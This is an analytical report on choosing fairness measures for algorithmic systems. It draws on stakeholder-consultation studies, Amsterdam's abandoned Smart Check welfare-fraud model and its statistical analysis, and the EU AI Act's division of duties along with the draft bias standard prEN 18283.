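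Unequal voting power would break the tie. Participants at 412 Food Rescue gave the staff 46% of the votes on average, because the staff run the service and know it best. If the vendor gave managers 46% and each of the other two groups 27%, predictive parity would win under the Borda rule. But an employer has more to gain by disadvantaging applicants than a food charity has by disadvantaging its partners, so applicants might not agree to those weights.

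The vendor should first ask each group why it prefers its measure. The community organisation may favour demographic parity because it distrusts the supervisors' ratings that define "qualified". If a better label would persuade it to put equal opportunity first, that measure would have a majority. The managers may want predictive parity because bad hires are expensive, and an extra interview could reduce that worry.

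If the groups still disagree, the vendor can ask each one for the largest gap it could tolerate and look for a model within all three limits. *EARN Fairness* (2024) combines these steps. Each person privately ranks three measures, sets thresholds and gives reasons. The group then meets to choose or define a measure everyone can accept. The private session protects people who might defer to a manager, though the meeting may still favour confident speakers. If no compromise exists, someone accountable has to either make the choice and explain it to the groups that lost, or decide not to use the model.

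### What people choose

Cheng and colleagues interviewed eight social work students, most of whom had experience as social workers, and four parents. They asked about five attributes, including the child's age and the family's race. Participants considered equalised odds appropriate in 66.7% of their answers, demographic parity in 43.3%, and leaving the attribute out of the model in 41.7%. Many supporters of equalised odds wanted high accuracy for everyone and objected to enforcing the measure by making predictions worse for one group. Researchers who only counted votes for each measure would miss this objection.

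Participants agreed less often on individual cases. All 12 gave the same answer for only one of the 14 pairs of cases, in which one allegation was more serious than the other. When two cases differed only in the child's age, six participants would have given priority to the younger child and five would have treated the children equally. So few participants can't tell us much about parents or social workers in general, but their disagreement shows the risk of consulting only one or two people.

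Luo and colleagues recruited 30 people with no expertise in AI and analysed the choices of the 26 who judged fairness by the model's outcomes. The other four cared about which features the model should use to assess whether someone can afford a loan. The 26 produced 128 pairings of a feature with a fairness measure, and only six people used the same measure in all their pairings. Participants chose counterfactual fairness most often (31 pairings), followed by their own definitions (28), and nobody chose demographic parity.

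The participants also wanted to compare a broader range of groups. They each selected about six features, and 15 participants included whether the applicant had a registered telephone, which no discrimination law protects. One called the use of telephone numbers "nonsense". A lender might never have thought to test for a gap between applicants with and without a registered telephone.

The two studies seem to conflict. In the child-welfare interviews, participants gave the same answer for about 88% of the attributes when asked about a given measure, while most participants in the credit study switched measures. The difference may come from the questions. Cheng and colleagues asked whether each of three measures was appropriate for five attributes, whereas Luo and colleagues gave participants 20 features and let them choose from eight measures or invent one. Someone can find demographic parity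 acceptable without choosing it as the best option.

The method of asking affected answers at 412 Food Rescue too. One staff member gave more weight to income and poverty when she wrote rules, but to travel time when she compared individual charities, which reminded her of daily operations. She chose the model based on her comparisons. A designer who used only one method would have recorded only one of these views as her preference.

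Participants in the credit study who chose equalised odds for foreign workers tolerated an average gap of 3.2%, much smaller than the 10% or 20% that developers often accept. This is useful evidence that customary tolerances may seem too loose to the people affected. The figure is less useful as a specification, because the study's test data covered only 200 applicants. With that many applicants, the hiring vendor could not rule out a gap of 21 points in true positive rates. Participants also did not have to say how many sound loans they would give up for a smaller gap.

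### Whether people understand the measures

If participants misread a measure, their votes for it may not express their values. Cheng and colleagues found that participants understood the same question in three ways. Some thought it asked whether equal rates would be enough for fairness, others whether fairness required equal rates, and others whether the algorithm should be forced to produce them, so a "no" meant different things. *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI* cites earlier evidence that the public interprets a measure differently depending on how it is explained.

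Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, tested understanding by giving 35 human resources employees and 35 job seekers a dashboard about a system that suggests vacancies to candidates. The dashboard showed four fairness measures and combined them into an overall score. Participants answered the same questions about how it worked before and after using it for about 17 minutes.

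The 70 participants had to name the group that fared worst on an attribute of their choice. Of these, 42 succeeded, 14 gave unclear answers, such as "gender" instead of "female", and 14 were wrong. The median score on the questions was only 39.6% before the tasks and 43.2% afterwards, and people with higher scores were no better at finding the worst-off group. Those who spent longer on the task did better. The dashboard made the worst scores easy to see, so participants could identify a disparity without knowing what the measures meant.

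Participants' confidence that they understood the tool was a poor guide to their actual scores. The correlation between the two was only 0.26, compared with 0.51 between confidence and prior familiarity with fairness measures. The professionals did no better than the job seekers. Verheyden and colleagues conclude that schemes like WeBuildAI should check people's understanding before weighting their opinions, because a forceful opinion may rest on a mistake.

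Low scores partly reflect unfamiliarity with the tool, because questions about the dashboard's overall score accounted for 72% of the marks and questions that explicitly asked for the measures' definitions for only 16%. Requiring people to pass a comprehension test could also exclude them from a decision about values. A job seeker who cannot define counterfactual fairness still knows what six more months without work would mean for her. The vendor can ask her about that in plain language, have someone else translate her answer into a formula, then show her cases in which the formula gives different results and ask whether they match what she meant. It makes more sense to use a short quiz to prompt further explanation than to decide who can vote.

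### Who takes part, and what they may decide

The people who take part in a consultation often differ from those the system affects most. Researchers recruited parents for the child-welfare study through their own social media and through parent groups, so these parents may never have faced an investigation. In the credit study, 29 of the 30 recruits had a university degree. At 412 Food Rescue, all but one of the participants were white, and the people who eat the food took no part. Lee and colleagues explain that these clients generally know nothing about how donations reach a charity, and that the non-profit had no contact details for them. Staff at the charities spoke for them instead.

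That was a reasonable way to learn about deliveries, but clients know better than anyone whether the food is useful to them. The voting weights widened the gap. Three staff members shared 46 votes and eight charity representatives shared 24, so each staff member had about 15 votes and each charity representative had three.

Better recruitment can help. Lee and colleagues planned to seek out minority participants next, and a vendor could pay people for their time and approach applicants whom an employer has rejected. The vendor should also report who was missing. Unrepresentative groups are still useful for finding harms, because one person's report of a harm can be true even if that person is unusual. However, such groups are a poor basis for a general claim such as "applicants prefer equal opportunity".

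Consultation can also start too late, because someone has usually decided to build the system by the time participants compare measures. *What if I Don't Like any of the Choices?* uses the assignment of students to schools to argue that collecting individual preferences may hold back social justice. Parents who rank the available schools, for instance, cannot use that ranking to ask for more good schools. The paper accepts that preferences are a useful signal but calls for more expressive forms of democratic participation.

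An organiser can meet part of this objection by asking about the problem before proposing a model, and by including "none of these" among the answers. The 28 custom definitions in the credit study show that people use this freedom when they have it. But "do not build it" is a real option only if the organiser has promised to act on that answer. *Participation in the age of foundation models* associates the strongest form of participation with communities that help decide whether a model should exist.

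Sloane and colleagues fear "participation-washing", in which organisations use consultation to gain legitimacy without giving up power. They note that some cities require workshops before approving building projects, and that experts can hold these workshops without considering residents' needs. *Power to the People?* gives a commercial precedent in large American firms, which adopted participatory design for office technology in the 1970s and 1980s because it improved products and saved money, whether or not the participants gained anything.

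All the participants in the 412 Food Rescue study said that the process improved their trust in the algorithm and the organisation, and eight became more sympathetic to the organisation. This trust may be deserved, since their models did influence the recommendations, but a company could seek the same goodwill through workshops that changed nothing. One volunteer's reaction suggests that an open process can guard against this. It let her see that staff gave little weight to poverty and access to food, which she disagreed with. She then trusted the organisation less, although she still considered the algorithm fair.

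An organiser can say in advance which decisions participants can change, and afterwards publish what they asked for and what it did in response. If it cannot name any such decision, it should tell participants that it is only informing them.

### Consultation about general-purpose models

Sloane and colleagues see a conflict between deep participation and companies' expectation that their products will spread to new markets at little extra cost. The conflict is sharpest for general-purpose models. With 50 uses in 30 countries, as in the earlier example, a 20-person workshop for each combination would require 30,000 participants. A worldwide survey would be cheaper, but the answers would be hard to apply. For example, developers couldn't tell from the answer "treat everyone the same" how a chatbot should respond to a question about pregnancy.

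*Participation in the age of foundation models* proposes a middle layer, the "subfloor", between the general model and its individual applications. People in one field, such as finance, would develop shared data, norms and rules for that field, and communities would then shape particular uses. For example, borrowers' groups could help write one set of lending tests, which many banks could reuse before each consulted its own customers. This would avoid much repetition and give participants something concrete to discuss. They would not control the base model, however, and its biases may persist when a bank adapts it by prompting. The developer would therefore also have to respond to what participants found.

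### Simulated stakeholders

A developer short of time might ask a language model to answer in the applicants' place. In *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, Fell (2026) tested a careful version of this on home energy use. Twelve people in the UK filled in a survey, and GPT-5 used their answers to write a description of each person. In an interview of about an hour, each person corrected their description, compared the resulting agent's answers with their own, and refined the agent where the answers differed. Fell then asked the people and the agents new questions separately.

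Ten of the 12 strongly agreed that their agent represented their preferences well, but the new answers matched only some of the time. The agents resembled one another more than the people did, and never chose a neutral answer. One question was about charging electric cars more slowly when renewable power is scarce. Whenever a person and an agent took opposite sides, the agent was in favour and the person against. People worried that they might need the car urgently, while the agents stressed the benefits to the grid. The interviews had not covered car charging, so the agents had no information about that risk.

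Fell calls the process an "overtrust engine". Participants had seen their own agent improve, but could not see that all the agents leaned the same way. Some participants also changed their opinion after reading the agent's answer, so a simulation meant to report people's values may change those values.

Gröner and Chiou (2026), in *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, compared GPT-4o with 30 people in a test of software that learns a user's preferred writing style. They found hints of bias and a lack of depth in GPT-4o's text and judgments. Both studies are small, and neither concerned fairness measures. Newer models may also imitate people better.

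More accurate simulations would be more useful for predicting common answers and for finding confusing questions before a workshop. They still could not reveal a harm that nobody has yet described, such as a rating form that counts medical appointments as absences. A simulated applicant also cannot agree to a trade-off on behalf of the people who will live with it. WeBuildAI's models also vote on people's behalf, and the learned versions matched participants' choices on 56% to 94% of new comparisons. But the participants had trained those models themselves, could inspect them, and could choose a different one if they disagreed with the result.

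## Amsterdam's welfare model: a fairness target chosen for its context and tested in use

Few developers know as much about a deployment context as the city of Amsterdam did when it built Smart Check, a model for choosing which welfare applications to investigate. The city planned to use its own staff to run the model on its own residents, and it consulted people on welfare. It began designing the model in 2019 and abandoned it in November 2023, after a trial on live applications.

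The case is unusually well documented because the city complied at once with a public records request. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, studied the model with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw*. Data protection law barred the city from handing over individual records, so its staff ran the reporters' tests and returned totals. Lighthouse Reports published the results in *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. The reporters acknowledge that they had to trust the city's totals and that the city could not exactly reproduce some of its earlier figures.

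### The aim and the records

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker checks the application for irregularities and can pass it to investigators. They may request bank records, summon the applicant to city hall or visit the home unannounced, and payments may be delayed in the meantime. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to figures from Harry Bodaar, a policy adviser to the city and former fraud investigator. The figures appear in *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the Pulitzer Center's republication of the MIT Technology Review article.

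The city wanted Smart Check to take over the caseworker's first screening, so that fewer people would be investigated and investigators would find errors in a larger share of cases. The city projected savings of €2.4 million a year and expected to keep up to 125 residents out of debt collection. It also wanted to avoid bias against vulnerable groups. The national government had resigned in 2021 because it had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud, most of them migrants or the children of migrants.

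Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that lets people see how each feature affects a score. It used 15 features, including an applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of registered addresses. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can reveal ethnicity. The model flagged any application with a score above 0.56. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the national Algorithm Register, one employee would then check whether the flag was sound, another would investigate, and a third would make the decision.

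The developers trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, each labelled by whether the application had been "investigation worthy". The city admitted that this label was open to subjective interpretation. More than half of the training cases were labelled worthy, but according to Bodaar's figures, more than half of investigations found no wrongdoing. If both figures describe similar cases, some applications were labelled worthy even though the investigator found nothing wrong. The model could then flag more people like these without adding to its false positives.

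The training cases also differed from the people the model would screen. They came from investigations, so they mostly described people already under suspicion. Caseworkers flagged only about 7% of all beneficiaries.

### Why the city chose false positive share

The city measured fairness by false positive share, the number of people wrongly flagged in a group divided by the total number of people in that group. It chose this measure after considering how needless investigations affect people, because it wanted to spread that burden evenly. It rejected the false discovery rate, the share of flagged people who were wrongly flagged (one minus the positive predictive value). The city argued that this rate concerns the efficiency of the predictions more than their impact on vulnerable groups.

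This is a good example of choosing a measure based on the consequences of an error. The measure is also practical, because the city could calculate it by investigating only the people the model flagged. To calculate the false positive rate, the city would also have needed to know how many unflagged applications were sound.

The drawback is that false positive share depends on the base rate:

False positive share = false positive rate × (1 − base rate)

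Two groups can therefore have the same false positive share even though a blameless person in one is more likely to be wrongly flagged. Suppose 40% of one group and 60% of another are worth investigating. If the false positive share is 12% in both, the model wrongly flags 20% of the blameless people in the first group and 30% in the second.

### What the welfare recipients' council said

The city presented its plan in autumn 2021 to the Participation Council, a 15-member advisory committee of benefit recipients, advocates and others who represent them. After two more meetings, the city cut the number of variables it was considering, including some that might introduce bias, such as age.

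The council still opposed the project. In March 2022 it wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and that the city should stop it. It argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so screening everyone with an algorithm was disproportionate. The 3% figure is roughly consistent with the city's own data, since caseworkers flagged about 7% of people and more than half of investigations found nothing. The council then stopped taking part, and the city continued the project without it.

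The recipients thus influenced the list of features but not the decision to build the model. In *Slimme Check*, Goelzer (2024) calls the council's input on the algorithm's design and use valuable. That is fair for the features, but it leaves out the council's main advice. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, thinks the council would never have supported Smart Check because its members were too emotional about the benefits system and feared another scandal.

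Other recipients might well have agreed with the council. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025) summarises surveys of more than 3,200 people in the United States and Britain, in which benefit recipients were more sceptical of AI in welfare decisions than non-recipients. Non-recipients overestimated how much recipients would trust it, even when the researchers paid them for accurate guesses. However, the surveys were about AI that decides claims, while Smart Check only chose which ones to investigate.

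### The first model under four measures

In May 2022 the city's analysts examined how the model handled applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts investigated the flagged applications again, without consequences for the applicants, to find out which flags were wrong. The model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. Lighthouse Reports calculated four measures of the first model for Dutch and non-Dutch nationals:

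| Measure | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of the group | 53.04% | 34.58% |
| False positive share | 17.68% | 13.70% |
| False positive rate | 43.88% | 25.86% |
| False discovery rate | 33.33% | 39.60% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse on the first three measures. But a larger share of the flags against Dutch applicants were mistaken, so it treated them worse on the last measure, the false discovery rate. If the city had chosen that measure, it would have concluded that Dutch applicants were the ones who needed protection.

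Dividing a group's false positive share by its false positive rate gives the proportion of its applicants who were not worth investigating. This was about 40% for non-Dutch applicants and 53% for Dutch applicants, so the base rates of applicants worth investigating were about 60% and 47%. At those base rates, equalising the false positive share would have left a substantial gap in individual risk. If the city had lowered the non-Dutch share to match the Dutch share of 13.70%, a non-Dutch applicant who was not worth investigating would still have had a 34% chance of being wrongly flagged, compared with 26% for a Dutch one.

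The city's guide to fairness in AI, *The Fairness Handbook* (2022), came out in the same month. It attributes many biases to models that use sensitive information such as age or gender. Smart Check was biased even though it did not use age, gender or nationality.

The analysts also checked the caseworkers, which few organisations do before they introduce a model. The caseworkers had the opposite bias to the model's and were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. The model may have learned from their mistakes indirectly, although it had not simply copied them. If caseworkers sent Dutch applicants to investigators on weaker evidence, more of those investigations would have found nothing, and the model would have learned to treat Dutch applicants as lower risk than they were. Alternatively, staff may have been too quick to label non-Dutch applicants "investigation worthy". Either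 of these, or a real difference between the groups, could produce a base rate of 60% in one group and 47% in the other.

### Reweighting the training data

The city tried to correct the bias against migrants by changing how much each past case counted in training. It gave more weight to applicants worth investigating if they had a Western nationality and less if they had a non-Western one. It did the reverse for applicants not worth investigating.

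For example, suppose that 50 of 100 Western applicants and 60 of 100 non-Western applicants are labelled worthy. A developer could count each worthy Western case as 1.1 cases and each other Western case as 0.9. For non-Western applicants, the weights would be 0.92 for worthy cases and 1.125 for the others. Both groups would then appear to be 55% worthy, so the model would be less likely to treat a feature as a warning sign just because it is common among non-Western applicants. The correction is sensible if the original difference came from biased labels or selection. If the difference was real, the correction prevents the model from learning it.

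On the test data, the reweighting gave Western and non-Western applicants almost the same false positive share. Internal tests also suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. The city did not try to correct other disparities. Full-time parents had already been more likely than other applicants to be wrongly flagged, and that gap grew after the reweighting. The city later said that its bias analysis had not considered whether applicants had children.

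The gap in false discovery rates between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants also grew substantially. Lighthouse Reports calls this result mathematically guaranteed and says fairness work is like whack-a-mole, in that reducing bias on one measure always increases it on another. That overstates the theorem, which rules out only equality on several measures at once, so the gaps can still shrink together.

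The first model's own figures provide a counterexample. Suppose the city had cancelled a random 15% of the flags against non-Dutch applicants:

| Gap between the groups | First model | After cancelling 15% of non-Dutch flags |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18.5 points | 10.5 points |
| False positive share | 4.0 points | 1.3 points |
| False positive rate | 18.0 points | 11.4 points |
| False discovery rate | 6.3 points | 6.3 points |

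Three gaps shrink and the fourth stays the same, because random cancellation removes correct and mistaken flags in equal proportion. If the model also found more of the Dutch applications that deserved investigation, without wrongly flagging anyone else, the fourth gap would shrink too. Cancelling flags by nationality would be bad policy, and probably unlawful, but the example shows that the trade-off in Amsterdam resulted from this particular correction. The theorem is even less relevant to parents, whose position worsened because of how the new weights affected the model. The city could have looked for weights that avoided this.

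### The pilot

In 2023 the city used the reweighted model on live applications, and a flag could now lead to an investigation. The model screened nearly 1,600 applications during the pilot, which Lighthouse Reports dates from June to August and the city's register entry lists as April to July.

Bias reappeared in the opposite direction. The model was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and it also wrongly flagged Dutch nationals more often than non-Dutch ones. It sent more people to investigators than the old process had, and was hardly any better at finding applications that warranted investigation.

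Lighthouse Reports suspects that the threshold was too low, and a rough calculation supports this. A score of 0.56 corresponds to odds of 0.56/0.44, or 1.27. If half of the training cases were worthy and the scores were calibrated on them, a score of 0.56 meant a 56% chance. Suppose that only 7% of live applications were worthy, which makes the odds for an average application 7/93, and that nothing else had changed. The same score then means:

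1.27 × 7/93 ≈ 0.096

These odds equal a chance of about 9%. To flag only applications with at least a 56% chance, the city would have needed a threshold of about 0.94. The 7% is the share that caseworkers flagged, which may differ from the share that should have been flagged, but the mismatch would matter even if the true share were two or three times as high.

A higher threshold would have reduced the number of investigations. Its effect on the gaps between groups is harder to predict, because it would also have changed who was flagged.

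### How much of the reversal could be chance?

Lighthouse Reports gives the 22% gap between women and men without a margin of error. The margin depends on how many people the model wrongly flagged. Suppose that 800 of the applicants were women and 800 were men, and let p₁ and p₂ be the false positive shares for men and women. The standard error of the logarithm of p₂/p₁ is approximately:

√((1 − p₁)/(800p₁) + (1 − p₂)/(800p₂))

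This gives the following ranges:

| Men wrongly flagged | Women wrongly flagged | 95% confidence interval for women's extra risk |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.1% | −19% to +83% |
| 10% | 12.2% | −8% to +61% |
| 20% | 24.4% | +1% to +47% |

Chance could therefore explain the gap unless the model wrongly flagged at least about 18% of the men. In that case, it would have flagged at least 18% of male applicants in total, more than twice the share that caseworkers flagged in the beneficiary population. That is possible, given how low the threshold seems to have been, but it would be a very large increase for a system meant to reduce investigations.

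The gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants is even harder to judge, because Lighthouse Reports calls it substantial but gives no percentage. If a quarter of the applicants were non-Dutch and the underlying false positive share was 10% in both groups, chance could easily produce a difference of up to 3.4 percentage points. The city also supplied results for eight ways of dividing the applicants, by gender, citizenship, parenthood and several age limits. If these comparisons were independent and there were no real bias, the chance of at least one statistically significant gap would be 34%. The comparisons overlap, so the actual chance is probably lower.

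There are also reasons to think some of the reversal was real. The reweighting was meant to shift flags from non-Western to Western applicants, and it may have shifted too many when the model was used on a population unlike the training data. That would mean the model's fairness did not survive a distribution shift. This explanation fits the change for women less well, since the city had not reweighted by gender. The pilot's pattern also matches the caseworkers' earlier bias against women and Dutch nationals. Perhaps applications from these groups more often look suspicious when nothing is wrong, whether a caseworker or a model screens them.

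The city didn't need to prove bias to stop, because the burden reasonably fell on it to show that the model was not discriminating. De Koning said the city could not "definitely" say that. But the usual account of the case treats the reversal as established, and uncertainty about a gap is weaker evidence than a demonstrated reversal.

### Did the method fail?

Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* presents Smart Check as a system that followed every recommendation for responsible AI and still failed. The city did run bias tests, consult outside experts and choose an explainable model. But it did not follow the recipients' advice to stop, and it told the elected council only in the month the pilot was due to begin. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green councillor, felt the council had no real say. The threshold also looks like an ordinary technical error, so it is weak evidence about whether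 a more careful team could succeed.

Others could say the method worked, because the city tested the model on past cases, then on a limited number of live ones, and stopped when the results were poor. De Koning praised this approach as scientific, though he wanted about 12 more months of testing. The city spent roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte, which is modest compared with the harm a biased system could do over many years. Still, some of the people the model wrongly flagged in the pilot may have been investigated. A silent trial on current applications could have shown that the model flagged too many people without that risk.

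This defence is also incomplete because the bias did not end when Amsterdam stopped using the model. The city went back to caseworkers, whom its own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, objects that people treated the return to caseworkers as if it were not a decision. Nobody can say with confidence whether the model was worse than the caseworkers during the pilot. The Pulitzer Center article says that a human reviewed the same applications, but according to Lighthouse Reports the model fully replaced the old process, so the city had nothing to compare it with.

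Human bias can also disadvantage different groups in different offices. Gore-Langton (2026), in *Minister seeks inquiry into benefit fines for non-Dutch surnames*, reports on an internal analysis at the UWV, a national benefits agency, which found that its fraud unit fined people with non-Dutch surnames more often and more harshly. A city that relied on Amsterdam's findings about caseworkers might therefore protect the wrong group.

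A third view is that the label was unfit from the start. This persuasively explains why the test results deserved little trust. A "false positive" was a flag that city staff later judged unwarranted, so an equal false positive share could mean equal treatment or merely that staff judged the groups by different standards. Reweighting could balance the labels but not make them more accurate. However, the label was just as subjective in the earlier tests, where the reweighted model did well, so something else must have changed by the time of the pilot, even if that was only the luck of a small sample.

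The Participation Council's objection would remain even with a perfect label. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, thinks it is wrong to use data on past behaviour to judge how people will act. He also warns that reweighting by nationality could leave bias against smaller groups, such as migrant women. Van Trigt (2026) reports in *Amnesty International* that the organisation wants governments to stop using risk-profiling algorithms altogether. These critics object to the system's purpose, so a better fairness measure would not resolve their objections.

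De Zwart suggested that the city could instead look for people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied. Someone the model missed would then go without money they were owed, while someone it wrongly selected might only receive an unnecessary letter. The city would therefore have more reason to equalise true positive rates than false positive shares.

Amsterdam has since planned a simpler experiment. In *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, a letter drafted for the city council in 2024, Gemeente Amsterdam concedes that it cannot prevent bias entirely because every human being has some. It proposes to add random checks to the ones that staff start because something looks suspicious, and to monitor whether bias plays a role. With random checks, the city could for the first time estimate how often each group's applications contain errors without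 relying on caseworkers' choices about whom to investigate.

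## Who must supply the context under laws and technical standards

Amsterdam both designed and ran Smart Check, so it controlled the model and knew the setting. With most systems, one organisation controls the model and another knows the setting. The hiring vendor chooses the label, the features and the threshold, while the call centre knows that its managers interview everyone on the list and that its supervisors reward short calls. A law that holds only the vendor responsible requires facts the vendor may not have, while a law that holds only the call centre responsible places the duty on an organisation that cannot change the model.

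### How the EU AI Act divides the work

The European Union's AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, which include those used in hiring, credit, education and welfare. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through a law known as the Digital Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). Its preamble says that delays in preparing technical standards had made compliance more burdensome than expected. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists the later deadlines for high-risk systems among the main changes. Hiring tools and other systems that the Act lists by use must comply from 2 December 2027, and systems built into products already covered by EU safety rules from 2 August 2028. There is therefore no evidence yet of how these duties work in practice.

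Most of the provider's duties depend on the system's "intended purpose". The consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) defines this as the use the provider intends, "including the specific context and conditions of use". The provider states it in the instructions, the sales material and the technical documentation. The hiring vendor therefore cannot leave the use open, but it can decide how much detail to give. It might write "selecting call-centre applicants for interview" or only "screening job applicants".

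*Article 10* of the EU AI Act requires providers to use data that are sufficiently representative and that reflect the particular "geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting" where the system will be used, as far as its intended purpose requires. Providers must also state their assumptions about what the data measure, and look for gaps and for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination. If this rule had applied to the health-cost algorithm, its developers would have had to write down that they were using spending to measure need, and a reviewer could have objected.

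A vendor that says its system is for call centres therefore needs data suited to call centres. One that says its system is for all employers ought to need data from many kinds of workplace, which would give vendors a reason to claim a narrow use. But a regulator could also read a vague purpose as requiring nothing specific, and vendors would benefit from being vague. Article 10's value for fairness depends heavily on which reading prevails.

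The provider then passes information to the deployer through the instructions for use. These must state the intended purpose, the accuracy the deployer can expect and any foreseeable circumstances that may put fundamental rights at risk. They must also give the system's performance for specific groups, but only "when appropriate".

A deployer can become a provider if it changes what a system is for, as when a company turns a general-purpose chatbot into a tool for ranking CVs. Under the amendments in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the chatbot's original provider must then share technical documentation and known limitations, and give access for testing. This duty does not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A separate rule still requires the provider of a high-risk system and any company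 that supplies a model for it to agree in writing on information and technical access.

### What deployers must find out

Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires some deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a high-risk system. The duty applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and organisations that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. A bank that scored borrowers with the vendor's model would have to carry out an assessment, and so would a city that used it to hire clerks. A privately owned call centre that used it to hire staff would not, even though hiring is a high-risk use.

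The assessment has six parts:

- the process in which the deployer will use the system
- how long and how often it will use the system
- the groups likely to be affected in that setting
- the specific harms those groups may suffer
- the arrangements for human oversight
- what the deployer will do if the harms occur, including how it will handle complaints

Honest answers to the first four of the six parts would cover much of what a domain study looks for. None of the six requires a fairness measure, a tolerated gap, or consultation with the people affected. In similar cases, the deployer may reuse an earlier assessment, including one by the provider. If it reuses the provider's, the authority may learn only what the provider assumed about the setting.

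The deployer must report the results to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator for such products. Article 27 does not require the deployer to tell the provider, who has usually finished the design by then. Article 26 also requires deployers to monitor the system and, where relevant, inform the provider, but only once the system is in use.

*Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU’s AI Act* argues that the assessment is a minimum, so national authorities may examine a system more rigorously before public bodies deploy it. According to the paper, the provider's duties are fully harmonised across the EU. If that is right, a country could require its cities to study a setting in more depth, but could not add its own rules for how vendors design their products.

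The Omnibus also makes it easier for deployers to measure disparities. According to its preamble, bias can also result from what deployers do. The new Article 4a lets deployers process sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, but it expressly does not require them to look for bias. It forbids them to pass the sensitive data to anyone else, so the call centre could not send individual ethnicity records to the vendor. The call centre could presumably run the analysis itself and share the totals, as Amsterdam's staff did for the reporters.

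### The draft standard on bias

The Act does not specify which fairness measure to use or how large a gap is acceptable. It leaves such details largely to technical standards, which the European Commission requests from the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC. Companies don't have to follow these standards, but *Standardised bias?* (Davis and Schmidt, 2025) explains that a provider that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the Act. A standard can therefore settle these details in practice.

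The standard on bias, prEN 18283, is still a draft. According to CEN-CENELEC's *European standards supporting the AI Act*, the Commission requested it to support the Act's rules on data, and a working draft went out for comment in March. A version for public comment followed in October. *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means* (Napolitano, 2026) describes the procedure the draft sets out for providers.

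The provider first identifies the groups at risk, starting from the characteristics listed in Article 21 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, such as sex, ethnic origin, disability and age. It then chooses a measure for each risk and justifies the choice. The draft states that a system cannot achieve its best result on every measure at once. Before testing, the provider decides what errors it will tolerate. It records all of this in a "bias profile", which becomes part of the technical documentation.

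For the call centre, the vendor might identify the wrongful rejection of disabled applicants as a risk, choose equal opportunity as its measure because a rejected applicant has no second chance, and tolerate a gap of ten percentage points. The order of these steps matters because a provider that saw its results before choosing a measure could pick whichever one suited its argument. Smart Check's first model, for example, looked biased against different groups on different measures.

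Napolitano adds that the provider must show that a system is acceptable, instead of presuming that it is until someone proves otherwise. One way to apply this rule is to require the whole confidence interval for a gap to lie within the tolerance. The hiring model had equal true positive rates in groups A and B, but its interval ran from −21 to +21 points, so it would fail with a tolerance of ten points. With the same rates, the vendor would need about 123 qualified applicants in each group to pass. This would stop vendors from treating a lack of data as evidence of fairness. But the original data would have been enough if the vendor had chosen a tolerance of 25 points. Fixing a tolerance in advance prevents a vendor from adjusting it to the results, but does not ensure that it is strict.

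According to Napolitano, the draft requires testing of the data and the system's output but only recommends testing real-world outcomes. The abstract in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the German standards body DIN, is consistent with this: it covers bias in data and in the system or model but does not mention outcomes. At the call centre, the required tests would miss a hiring gap that arose because interviewers turned away more of the qualified candidates from group B, since the model's output would still satisfy equal opportunity.

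### Flexible, or too lenient?

The right measure depends on the setting, so a standard that prescribed one measure for every hiring tool, loan model and hospital alarm would often be wrong. The draft requires a provider to give reasons for its choice, which regulators can then question. Davis and Schmidt think standards bodies could easily write guidance that is too vague to help anyone or too prescriptive for the variety of systems and values. They expect providers would need many documents to cover different situations. A common procedure that lets providers choose the measure is a reasonable response to that problem.

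Napolitano objects that companies still decide what fairness means and that the people affected cannot see what they decided. Only the provider and the authorities can see the bias profile. Applicants have no right to know in advance which measure the vendor chose or how large a gap it tolerated. Most providers of the high-risk systems that the Act lists by use also assess their own compliance, without an outside auditor.

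Supplying the context can depend on outsiders, as it did with Facebook's job adverts. The campaign group Global Witness found that in France the platform showed adverts for preschool teachers to women 93% of the time, and adverts for mechanics to women 6% of the time, although the adverts did not target either sex. Meta, which owns Facebook, replied that its algorithms aim to reach the people most interested in an advert. Equality bodies in the Netherlands and France ruled that the system discriminated. A company that defined fairness as showing adverts to interested people could have recorded this pattern as acceptable. The evidence against the system came from observing who saw the adverts.

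DIN's abstract partly supports Napolitano's concern. The standard's scope includes bias "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification", which applicants do not write. Another draft, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18228 AI Risk Management*, likewise leaves providers to set their own criteria for acceptable risk.

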